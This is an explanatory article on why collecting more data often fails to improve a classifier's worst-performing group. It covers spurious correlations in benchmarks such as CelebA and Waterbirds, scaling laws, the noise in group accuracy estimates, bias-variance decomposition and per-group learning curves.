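# "Just collect more data": when additional data fails to improve a model's worst-performing group

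## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of answers, such as whether a face has blond hair or whether a comment is toxic. Machine-learning classifiers learn to do this from training examples labeled with the right answer. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of new test cases it gets right. Many classifiers with high average accuracy do badly on some identifiable subset of cases, which the average can hide. The usual advice is to collect more data, and this is good advice for raising the average in a wide range of settings. Whether it also helps the subset on which the classifier does worst depends on why the classifier fails there and which data is added.

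### One example: blond men in CelebA

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for hair colour, gender and other traits. Researchers often study this problem by training models to tell whether the person in a CelebA photograph has blond hair. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports 162,770 training images: 22,880 of blond women, 1,387 of blond men, 71,629 of non-blond women and 66,874 of non-blond men. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images.

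Each of these four subsets is a *group*, a set of examples that share an attribute, or an attribute together with the correct answer. The answer the model must predict (blond or not) is the *class label*, and the annotation that places an example in its group is the *group label*. Groups with many training examples are majority groups, and those with few are minority groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which is often, but not necessarily, the smallest group.

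Ordinary training takes no account of groups. It goes by the name *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM, and it looks for the model f that makes the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its class label, and the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example has equal weight, so a group's influence on the result is proportional to its size.

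Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard image network on CelebA in this way, with default settings. It scored 94.8% on average but only 41.1% on its worst group, which is below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

The two figures are consistent because average accuracy weights each group's accuracy by its share of the data. If blond men are as rare in the test set as in the training set, the model's 58.9% error rate on them would contribute only about 0.5 percentage points to its 5.2% average error. About nine tenths of the model's errors would then be on other groups, so a developer could remove all of those without improving accuracy on blond men.

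The choice of groups also affects how visible a failure is. If the researchers had divided the pictures by gender alone, the same mistakes would have lowered accuracy for men by about 1.2 points, which few people would have noticed.

The counts explain the failure. In the training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, so a model that answers "not blond" for every man is right about 98% of the time on men. This link between gender and hair colour is a *spurious correlation*, meaning it holds in the training data as a whole but fails for some groups. A prediction rule that relies on such a correlation is a *shortcut*. A rule can instead rely on a *core feature*, here the hair colour itself, whose relation to the label holds in every group.

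The blond men in the training set did not stop the model from using the shortcut, even though the shortcut gets all of them wrong. The network that Sagawa, Hashimoto and their co-authors trained had learned to classify at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including blond men. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) informally describe this as memorizing in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. A large network can apply the shortcut to the majority and fit the few exceptions through patterns that do not carry over to new pictures. Its training accuracy then looks perfect, and the problem appears only when the network is tested on new pictures of blond men.

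### Three more benchmarks

Much of the research on worst-group accuracy uses CelebA and three other datasets. The table gives their training counts, with one correction to the Waterbirds labels.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Groups | Smallest group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 162,770 | Blond women 22,880; blond men 1,387; non-blond women 71,629; non-blond men 66,874 | 0.85% |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | Landbirds on land 3,498; landbirds on water 184; waterbirds on water 1,057; waterbirds on land 56 | 1.2% |
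| MultiNLI | 206,175 | Contradiction: 57,498 without negation, 11,158 with; entailment: 67,376 without, 1,521 with; neutral: 66,630 without, 1,992 with | 0.74% |
| CivilComments (coarse version) | 269,038 | Non-toxic: 90,337 that mention an identity, 148,186 others; toxic: 17,784 that mention an identity, 12,731 others | 4.7% |

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and their co-authors made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The task is to classify the type of bird, and the background is the spurious feature. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right, but it would get every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong. In the validation and test sets, the designers split each type of bird evenly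 between the two backgrounds to have enough rare cases to measure. This creates a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. ERM scored 97.3% on average here (with the groups weighted back to their training proportions) and 60.0% on the worst group.

The table of Waterbirds counts in Idrissi and colleagues reverses both the bird and background labels. It lists 56 landbirds on water and 3,498 waterbirds on water. The error is easy to miss because the reversed labels also fit the 95% rule. The correct label for the group of 56 is waterbirds on land, according to the original dataset paper. If 56 is 5% of the waterbirds, there are about 1,100 waterbirds in total, so 1,057 are on water and the remaining 3,682 birds are landbirds. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) also describes waterbirds on land and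 landbirds on water as the uncommon pairs.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with such a word and 30% of the rest. But only 7% of all pairs contain one, so a shortcut based on negation helps on only a small part of the data, whereas the background in Waterbirds is informative on every image. ERM scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

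CivilComments contains online forum comments that the model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. The coarse version records whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, including male, female, black, white, Christian and Muslim. Comments that mention one are toxic about twice as often as the others (16.4% versus 7.9%). The smallest group in this version has 12,731 examples, more than nine times as many as the blond men in CelebA, so a lack of examples is a less obvious explanation for poor performance here.

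### The case for more data

The advice grew out of a long series of results in which more data helped. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted to improve a grammar checker and asked where a fixed amount of effort would help most. Their task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right choice, so no one had to label it by hand. They trained four learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times the largest training corpus previously used for the problem, and tested them on text from the Wall Street Journal, a source they had excluded from training. Average accuracy over ten sets of confusable words rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of corpus size and was still rising at a billion words. They suggested that researchers reconsider how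 they divided time and money between algorithms and corpora.

Even in this study, the gains varied between the word pairs that made up the average. Going from a million words to a billion cut the error rate on "then" and "than" from 3.8% to 1.2%. On "among" and "between", the rate fell from 18.2% to 9.8%, so more than half of the errors on the harder pair remained after a thousandfold increase in text. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, a reply to Banko and Brill, examined a simpler problem, estimating the frequency of single words. With a billion words, many of the estimates stabilized, but some still did not.

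Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira turned this outlook into advice for researchers in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that researchers should stop behaving as if their goal were "extremely elegant theories" and make use of data, "the best ally we have" (Pereira, 2009). This was an argument about how to do research, and the experiments that quantified it for deep learning came later.

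Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, trained image networks on 300 million web pictures and then adapted them to standard tasks. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, even though about a fifth of the labels were wrong. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.2 million training images, the extra pictures raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%. Larger networks gained more from them than smaller ones. The collection was lopsided, with over two million images of flowers and 131 of train conductors, and about 2,000 of its 18,291 categories had fewer than 20 images each. The researchers noted that training worked despite this imbalance, but they reported average scores over benchmarks, which can be high even when accuracy on rare categories is low.

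Two further studies gave the trend a formula. A *learning curve* plots error against the number of training examples. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured such curves in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found that over a wide range they follow a power law:

error ≈ α × m^β

Here m is the number of examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative exponent that sets how steep the curve is. Theory had mostly predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1, but the measured values usually lay between −0.07 and −0.35, so error fell much more slowly than predicted. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data at −0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at −0.07. The power law stops holding when there is very little data, where the model does hardly better than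 guessing, and when there is enough that the curve flattens at an error no further examples can remove.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found the same shape for language models trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The exponent was about −0.095, so each doubling of the data lowers the loss by about 6%, provided the model is large enough. The paper also reports tests on kinds of text that differed from the training text, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss on these fell along with the loss on text like the training data, but stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. This is the most encouraging of the early results for someone with a weak group, because the gains extended to data that the training set did not match. However, the gap did not close, and each of these collections also mixes many groups,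 which the comparison did not separate.

The scaling laws in these early studies assumed an unlimited supply of fresh text, as *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) points out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how practice has since moved to far more text per model parameter, with the quality and diversity of that text mattering as much as its volume. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) add data quality to the formula as a separate variable.

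### Why the average improves

Suppose the training and test examples are independent draws from the same population. For any fixed model, the average loss on the training set then estimates the average loss on the population, with a random error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. ERM chooses the model with the lowest estimated loss. As the number of examples grows, its choice tends to get closer to the model with the lowest average loss on the population, which is the same loss the test set estimates. To meet this condition, Hestness and colleagues shuffled each dataset before cutting it into training sets of different sizes, so that small and large sets would have a similar make-up.

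The argument does not address the error on any single group. The average error can fall while the error on blond men stays the same or even rises, but the argument gives no reason to expect that outcome. Hair colour is visible in a photograph, so the best possible classifier for CelebA would rely little on gender, and ERM might find that classifier with enough pictures. The dispute is over how many pictures that would take, and whether spending the same money another way would produce such a classifier sooner.

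### Where the phrase comes from

The wording "just collect more data" comes from critics of the advice. Idrissi and colleagues, whose experiments showed that discarding majority examples can compete with much more elaborate methods, told readers to question this "mantra" when the goal is worst-group rather than average accuracy. They did not name anyone who holds it. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies the effect of adding one hospital's chest X-rays to another's in a training set. It describes collecting labelled data from additional sources as a commonly suggested way to make models generalize better, and cites Sun and colleagues for this.

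The citation offers only limited support for that. Sun and his co-authors hoped, with good reason, that their results would persuade the field not to undervalue data, but their evidence concerned average scores after training on a vast and varied collection, not hospitals or worst groups. The strong version of the claim, that more data of any kind will fix a model's performance on its worst group, can't be clearly attributed to anyone. Refuting only that version would be unfair, since most people who give the advice probably mean something more sensible.

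### Four things "more data" can mean

The effect of collecting more data depends heavily on which data a developer adds. Some new data changes the *allocation*, which is the share of the training set that comes from each group, and some doesn't. For example, adding 10,000 pictures to CelebA changes its allocation only if the mix of groups in the new pictures differs from the mix already in the dataset.

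| What the 10,000 new pictures are | Blond men afterwards | Their share of the training set | Share of men who are blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No new pictures) | 1,387 | 0.85% | 2.0% |
| More in the same proportions | about 1,472 | 0.85% | 2.0% |
| More of the majority only (here non-blond men) | 1,387 | 0.80% | 1.8% |
| More of the worst group | 11,387 | 6.6% | 14.6% |
| Data from another source | depends on the source | depends on the source | depends on the source |

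A developer who runs the existing collection process for longer gets more data in the same proportions. This adds 85 blond men and leaves the spurious correlation as strong as before. The power-law studies describe average error in this case. Banko and Brill's training data also fits this case, because they kept the mixture of sources constant as the corpus grew.

Data collection can easily add only majority examples, because common cases are usually the easiest to collect. These examples strengthen the correlation and give the model no new information about the worst group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues simulated a related change with 3,000 artificial training points, each with a core and a spurious feature. Raising the majority's share increased worst-group error in both small and large models. But because they kept the total at 3,000, each added majority point replaced a minority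 one, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the harm came from adding majority points and how much from losing minority ones.

Collecting more data from the worst group, blond men, gives the model more examples of them and also makes being a man weaker evidence against being blond. About 20,000 additional blond men would make hair colour independent of gender in the training set, since men would then be blond as often as women. This is difficult in practice because someone has to know which group is failing and find 20,000 new examples of a rare kind.

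The effect of adding data from another source is the hardest to predict. A second photo archive might contain many blond men, and its different cameras and lighting might make the model rely less on features specific to the first archive. But if blond people are more common in one archive than in the other, any feature that reveals which archive a photo came from also helps to predict hair colour. The combined training set then contains a spurious correlation that neither archive had alone.

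## How to measure the worst group and find out why it fails

Before paying for more data, a developer needs to know which group the model performs worst on, how large the shortfall is and what causes it. When a group is small, even measurements of the model's performance on it are unreliable.

### How precise is a group's accuracy?

Suppose a model classifies 40 of 50 test pictures from some group correctly. Its measured accuracy is 80%, but a different 50 pictures would probably give a different figure. The standard error estimates the typical size of this random variation:

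standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of test cases from that group. For 80% accuracy on 50 cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 11 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. The size of the whole test set doesn't affect this interval, which would be the same if those 50 cases were part of a set of 20,000 pictures. Halving the interval takes four times as many cases from the group, and someone has to find them and pay for their group labels.

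The same arithmetic applies to a gap between two groups. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide the gap by the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. A result above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If a model scores 90% on 2,000 cases from one group and 80% on 50 cases from another, the ratio is only about 1.75, so the ten-point gap could still be due to which 50 cases were in the test set.

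These intervals allow for chance in the test cases but not in the training set, which is also a random draw. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of that draw by training 101 models on random resamples of the same training data and comparing their answers on the same test cases. One of their datasets was COMPAS, a standard benchmark for predicting reoffending from criminal defendants' records. For nearly a quarter of its test cases, the models split almost evenly between the two answers.

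Individual models also differed widely in their error rates for each group. With logistic regression, the gap in false-positive rates between white and non-white defendants averaged 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Much of the earlier literature reported larger gaps, usually from a few models. Cooper and his co-authors found that most gaps on common fairness benchmarks were small when averaged over many models, with two exceptions. A developer who sees a gap in one trained model should therefore retrain it several times before spending money to close the gap.

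### Why the lowest score is too low

Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward, because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. Suppose four groups all have a true accuracy of 80%. Their test scores will vary around 80%, and the lowest will usually fall below it. If the errors are independent and roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is below the true value by a multiple of σ that depends on the number of groups. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) gives the multiples as 0.564 for two groups, 0.846 for three, 1.029 for four and 1.163 for five.

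| Test cases per group | 95% interval around 80% | Expected lowest score of four groups that are all truly at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points | 74.2% |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | 77.1% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 78.7% |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 points | 79.4% |

With 50 test cases per group, a model that performs equally well on all four groups will typically appear to have a weak group scoring 74%. If the developer then collects more data for that group and retests the model on new cases, the group's score will probably rise even if the added data had no effect.

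Octadion and colleagues observed this effect on Waterbirds and CelebA. Their models returned a set of possible labels for each image, and the set was supposed to contain the right label 90% of the time. When they adjusted the procedure separately for each group, the sets contained the right label 90.2% of the time on average across groups, but the lowest group averaged between 85.6% and 88.4%, depending on the setting. They then simulated a procedure that meets the 90% target exactly in every group. Its lowest group was at 87.0% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA, within half a point of the measured values, so almost none of the measured shortfall was real.

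Which group came last was unstable too. In each setting, the group that most often came last did so in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with the 25% expected if all four groups were tied. When all groups shared one procedure, real differences between them remained, and one group came last in 85% to 100% of evaluations of the ordinary ERM model. The downward bias and the instability are largest when the groups perform similarly, and they nearly disappear when one group performs much worse than the rest.

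### What happens when developers pick the best of many attempts

A developer who tries many options and reports the one with the highest worst-group score adds an opposite bias, since the winning score is partly luck. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured both effects in prompt optimization, which automatically searches for a better prompt, the written instruction given to a large language model, without changing the model or its training data. They scored each group by balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes.

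The CivilComments experiment compared 36 prompts with the original, grouping comments by which of eight identities each one mentioned. The best prompt raised the worst-group score by 1.9 points. The experiment then estimated what chance alone would produce by resampling the test set 4,000 times after subtracting each prompt's measured gain, so that no prompt had a real advantage. The best of the 36 still appeared to gain 2.7 points on average. For a typical prompt, the group that scored lowest on the full test set stayed lowest in only 47% of the resamples.

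Worst-group accuracy can also understate a real gain in the group that started out worst, because a different group can become the new minimum. In detecting toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy for Amharic, the lowest-scoring language, from 72.1% to 78.2%, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy for German fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, a change within the range of noise, and German became the new minimum. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

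The measure worked better on MultiNLI, where the groups were ten genres of text. The same genre came last under every prompt, and the best gain was 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected by chance. But the number of groups still mattered. On the whole test set, 17 of 22 optimized prompts showed a significant gain. When Marchenko and Somov randomly split the same examples into ten groups, with every prediction unchanged, typically none of the prompts showed a significant gain, because each group had a tenth of the data and the intervals were about three times as wide.

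Four prompts in the study significantly improved the score of the group that was worst at the start. None of these gains held when the researchers ran the prompts on two other language models, and in three of the eight comparisons the gain became a significant loss. Prompts may be more specific to one model than training data is, so this result may not apply to training data. But a developer who trains 36 models on different data mixtures and keeps the best has the same statistical problem, and will see a gain even when no mixture is better. Reporting the originally worst group's score next to the lowest group score avoids some of the confusion. Choosing that group on one part of the test data and measuring it on another is safer still.

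### Which groups to measure

All of this assumes the developer has defined the right groups. Accuracy on a broad group can hide a serious failure in a smaller one, as the accuracy for all men in CelebA hides the errors on blond men. Movva and colleagues found that the accuracy of clinical risk models often varied more within four commonly used ethnic categories than between them (cited in Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*).

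Finer groups would expose such failures, but they contain fewer test cases and so have wider confidence intervals. A developer can instead define a limited number of groups around suspected causes, such as scanner type or photo background, and collect enough test cases for each. This makes more sense than splitting the data in every possible way and looking at the lowest score.

A model can also do badly on a group because of something that happens to be more common in that group. Alloula and colleagues describe a model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays more accurately for one sex. Earlier researchers had tried, without success, to close the gap by balancing the data by sex and altering the parts of the images that differ between the sexes. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and heart monitor wires, which the model used as signs of disease and which were present in different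 proportions of men and women. When the researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

Alloula and her co-authors reproduced this situation in four datasets. In their X-ray version, the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images for one sex and 80% for the other. They then applied training methods that rebalance the influence of different groups, and varied how they defined the groups. Without rebalancing, accuracy averaged 70.5% for the worse of the two groups that showed the gap (the sexes, in the X-ray version). Rebalancing between those two groups did not improve this figure (69.4%). Rebalancing by the misleading attribute and the diagnosis together raised it to 77.9%, although neither defined the gap. In 10 of 16 experiments, rebalancing by the groups that showed the gap lowered overall performance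 on unbiased test data.

Data collection can fail in the same way. More X-rays of the sex on which the model performs worse would help little if drains and disease appeared together as often in the new images as in the old ones.

### Noise, bias and variance

Once a developer has established that a group really does worse, Chen and colleagues offer a way to tell what kind of remedy it needs. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random training set of the same size. For any given input there are then three possible sources of error:

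- *Noise* is the error of the best possible prediction from the available information. If 10% of patients with identical records die, the best prediction for them is survival, and it is wrong 10% of the time.
- *Bias* is the error that arises when the typical prediction of the retrained models (the majority vote, in classification) differs from the best possible one.
- *Variance* is the error that arises when individual models depart from the typical prediction because of the particular training set they received.

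Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that a group's expected error is the sum of the three, averaged over the group's cases:

expected error of group a = noise(a) + bias(a) + variance(a)

The gap in error between two groups is therefore the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. These terms add directly for squared error, but for a simple count of wrong answers, noise and variance are weighted, and the weights can be negative where the majority vote is wrong.

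The patients above show why the weights matter. Suppose 80% of the retrained models predict survival. The expected error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. With a larger training set, all the models might predict survival, and the error would fall to the noise level of 10%. Now suppose the type of model is unsuitable and 80% of the retrained models predict death. The expected error is 74%, and it rises to 90% if more data makes the rest predict death too. Reducing variance makes predictions more consistent, which lowers the error only where the usual prediction is right.

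More examples from the same distribution reliably reduce only variance. They may also reduce bias, for example by making it safe to train a more flexible model, but a model that is too simple for a group's pattern stays too simple however many examples it is trained on. The direct remedy for bias is a different model or training method. Noise remains until someone measures new variables that separate the cases or, if random labeling errors caused the noise, corrects the labels. Chen and colleagues do not address labels that are systematically wrong for one group, which could make a model look accurate when it is only reproducing the error.

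Ordinary training produced a 58.9% error rate on the blond men in CelebA, which variance alone can't explain. On any picture that the majority of retrained networks gets right, at most half of the networks can be wrong. If the majority were right on every blond man, the average error could therefore not exceed 50%. Assuming that 58.9% is typical of such networks, the majority must be wrong on at least 18% of the pictures. Since hair colour is visible in a photograph, bias towards the gender shortcut is a more likely cause of these errors than noise.

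Chen, Johansson and Sontag show that if two groups have different noise, no model can have the same expected error on both unless it receives additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible classifier. The best possible classifier has no bias or variance, so the gap in its error between the groups equals the difference in noise. If the noise is 5% in one group and 12% in another, even a perfect learner with unlimited data would leave a gap of 7 points. Closing this gap without new information would require making predictions worse than they could be for at least one group. However, a persistent gap doesn't prove that more data is useless, because worst-group accuracy can still improve up to 88%.

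### Three case studies

Chen and colleagues tried this approach on three prediction tasks and reached a different diagnosis in each. The first used US census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. But it wrongly classified 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of lower-earning women. So which sex is the worst group depends on which kind of mistake matters.

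Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in missed high earners by 40%. The researchers extrapolated that, with unlimited data of the same kind, the gap in missed high earners would still be about 4 points and the gap in false alarms would stay at about 8 points. A separate estimate suggested that men's incomes were noisier, with a noise level of 10% to 19%, compared with 4% to 7% for women's. The gap in missed high earners was especially large among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. The researchers suggested recording managerial jobs in more detail.

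The second task was to predict deaths in hospital from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Error was highest for patients in the category "Other" and lowest for Hispanic patients, although there were only 832 Hispanic patients and 18,377 white ones. A shortage of examples therefore can't fully explain the differences in error. Error fell in all five ethnic groups as the training set grew, and it appeared to approach a limit.

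Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error ranged from about 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those in the "Other" category. The researchers trained on increasing amounts of data and estimated that adding more patients would not reduce the error for this subset. They recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed medical histories instead. This conclusion applies to their model, a logistic regression on word frequencies. They did not test whether a model that uses more than word frequencies could extract the missing information from the notes.

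In the third task, the model predicted the star rating of a book review from its text. Of the 13,244 reviews, 18% were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Fitted curves suggested that both errors would approach almost the same limit, so the researchers attributed the gap to bias and variance rather than noise. They then kept the number of training reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from 10% to 100% of that. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's.

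Of the three results, this one most favours collecting more data, but the experiment used less than a quarter of the available reviews of men's books, which probably raised the error for men and exaggerated the reversal. It also used a different type of model from the main analysis. The fitted limits, 0.0011 and 0.0013, are also hard to believe, because they would mean that a model with enough data could predict star ratings almost perfectly, even though people who write similar reviews often give different ratings.

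### Plotting a learning curve for each group

The case studies all relied on one procedure, which a developer can run on existing data before collecting any more:

1. Set aside a test set with enough cases from every group.
2. Draw random subsets of the training data, for example an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of it, with the groups in their original proportions.
3. Train several models on each size, adjusting the training settings each time, and average the error of each group. Chen and colleagues averaged over 50 runs.
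4. Plot each group's error against the number of training examples and fit a curve.

The curve is the power law from the scaling studies, with an added constant:

error(a) ≈ α(a) × n^(−β(a)) + δ(a)

Here n is the number of training examples, and α, β and δ are positive numbers fitted separately for each group. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the error approaches δ, the floor. The floor includes the group's noise and any bias that more data does not remove. More data of the same kind can reduce the error by at most the difference between the current error and the floor. Chen and colleagues count only the group's own examples, which gives the same floor as counting all examples as long as the groups' proportions stay fixed. When the proportions change, the formula has to include the two counts separately, as a later scaling law by Rolf and colleagues does.

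In a hypothetical case, a model is trained on 10,000 examples from two groups. Group A has an error of 20% and a floor of 4%, and group B has an error of 21% and a floor of 19%. Both have β = 0.3, within the range that Hestness and colleagues measured. The error curves are then 4% + 16% × (n/10,000)^(−0.3) for A and 19% + 2% × (n/10,000)^(−0.3) for B.

| Training examples | Error of group A | Error of group B |
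|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 28.3% | 22.0% |
| 5,000 | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| 10,000 (now) | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| 20,000 | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| 40,000 | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Unlimited | 4.0% | 19.0% |

Doubling the data lowers A's error by 3.0 points and B's by 0.4. Lowering B's error by one point would take about ten times as much data. The developer might not notice B's 0.4-point improvement, since 1,000 test cases from group B give an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points.

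Tracking only the worst-group error would be misleading here. It fell from 28.3% to 23.7% and then to 21.0% as the data doubled twice, but the next doubling lowers it only to 20.6%, because B has replaced A, which was the worst group at the two smaller sizes. For B, the sensible next step is to train a more flexible model and see whether the error floor drops. If it does, bias was at least part of the problem. If several quite different models all level off near 19%, noise is the more likely cause, and the money is better spent on new variables or better labels.

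### How extrapolation goes wrong

The floor is the most useful number in the fit and also the least certain. Suppose the developer has measured group A only at 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples. A curve with a floor of 10% and a curve with no floor can both match the true errors exactly at the smallest and largest sizes and to within 0.2 points at the middle size. No realistic test set would be large enough to distinguish either curve from the true one. But for 20,000 examples, the three curves predict similar errors of 16.8%, 17.0% and 17.4%. A learning curve can therefore help the developer decide whether to double the data again, even when it can't show how low the error would go with unlimited data.

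Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data whose true noise they knew. They trained on between 32 and 131,072 examples, 200 times at each size, and extrapolated from several points along the way. Even with so many repetitions, the fitted floors were poor estimates of the noise, because the shrinking term still dominates the curve at practical sizes. They also showed that two such curves can cross twice, so a gap between groups can close and later reopen.

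A group's curve can be flat because the group is still too small for the power law to apply, and the model does little better than guessing on it. A developer who mistakes this for the group's error floor would stop collecting data just before it began to help. If the group's error is close to the guessing rate, adding a few hundred examples of that group is a better test than any extrapolation.

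The fitted curve also applies only to adding more data from the same source. It can't predict the effect of changing the allocation or adding patients from another intensive care unit, whose records may differ in ways that matter most for very small groups.

### When more data reveals more ambiguity

Learning curves describe whole groups, whereas *Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) looks for noise in individual training examples, mainly in tables of medical records. The method saves the model at several stages of training, records the probability P that each version gives to the correct label, and averages P × (1 − P) over the stages. This average is highest, at 0.25, when P stays at 50%, and close to zero when the model is confident. Examples with a low average are called "easy" if the model is right and "hard" if it is wrong. Most of the others are "ambiguous", and these are typically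 patients with similar records and different outcomes.

Seedat and colleagues applied the method to increasingly large portions of two datasets and found that the share of ambiguous examples increased with the amount of data. They attribute this to what they call feature collisions. In a small dataset, each patient may have a unique combination of age, symptoms and test results, so a model can separate those who died from those who survived. As the dataset grows, it includes more patients with the same recorded features but different outcomes.

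The researchers conclude that collecting more data without a plan "can sometimes do more harm", but their experiment doesn't show this because it measured the share of ambiguous examples, not the error on new patients. The larger datasets may simply have revealed noise that was already there, in which case the model trained on more data could still be more accurate. The share also depends on the cutoff the researchers choose. Their standard rule treats every example above the median as ambiguous, so at least half of any dataset qualifies, yet elsewhere in the paper they report datasets in which up to 70% of examples are easy, which is impossible under this rule.

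Their experiments with additional variables support the diagnosis more directly. They kept the same patients and added variables in steps, starting with those least related to the outcome and moving to more informative ones. The share of ambiguous examples fell, and it fell most when they added the most informative variables. A developer could measure a candidate variable, such as a blood test, for a small sample of the worst group and check whether it separates the ambiguous cases before paying to collect it for everyone.

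## What happens when more data arrives in the same proportions

Collecting more data in the same proportions usually improves average accuracy. Accuracy on the worst group may improve, stay the same, or fall, depending largely on how well the core feature predicts the label compared with the shortcut.

### Unlimited data can leave the failure in place

Suppose a classifier has two clues for sorting pictures of birds into two equally common classes. The background matches the label in 95% of pictures, as in Waterbirds. The bird's shape, which is the core feature, matches the label in 90%, because some birds are small or half hidden. The two clues are independent given the label, so the background is equally likely to be misleading whether or not the shape is.

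The background and shape clues conflict in 14% of pictures. Only the background is right in 9.5% (0.95 × 0.10), and only the shape is right in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). Always following the background therefore makes the fewest errors. This gives 95% accuracy on average and 0% on the pictures where background and label disagree. Using the shape alone would give 90% in every group, but ERM would not produce that rule because its average accuracy is five points lower.

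The outcome changes if the shape is right 99% of the time:

| | Shape right 90% of the time | Shape right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Background right, shape wrong | 9.5% of pictures | 0.95% of pictures |
| Shape right, background wrong | 4.5% of pictures | 4.95% of pictures |
| Clue that the best classifier follows | Background | Shape |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 99% |
| Accuracy where background and label agree | 100% | 99% |
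| Accuracy where background and label disagree | 0% | 99% |

With the stronger core feature, more data helps because the classifier with the best average is also good on every group. With the weaker one, more data can make the worst group worse. For example, a learner might try both clues on the training set and keep the one that gives more correct answers. With 100 training pictures, it would keep the shape about 9% of the time by luck. With 1,000, it would almost never do so. Average accuracy would rise from about 94.5% to 95%, while expected accuracy on the conflicting pictures, which make up the worst groups, would fall from about 8% to zero.

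Some alternatives to ERM compare several environments, such as hospitals or time periods, and keep the features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied these methods using a linear model in which each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the multiple can differ between environments. They prove that if the multiple is the same everywhere, the comparison can't single out the core features at any sample size, because the spurious features are just as stable. If the multiples differ, the number of examples needed falls with the square of the difference, under some further conditions. Continuing the same collection process adds examples but no such differences.

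### Does the shortcut add information?

In the bird example, the background provides information about the label that the shape does not. Other spurious features are redundant once the core feature is known, and unlimited data has a different effect in that case. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyzed it in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In their model, the label is a number that depends only on the core feature, plus random noise, and the spurious feature correlates with the label only because it correlates with the core feature.

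One way to measure a model's reliance on the shortcut is to replace the core feature of an example with that of an unrelated one and leave the spurious feature in place. If the model's output still correlates with the original label, the spurious feature must be responsible. For ordinary linear regression with more examples than input variables, this correlation is provably zero on average. The spurious feature adds nothing to the regression, and only label noise disturbs the estimate.

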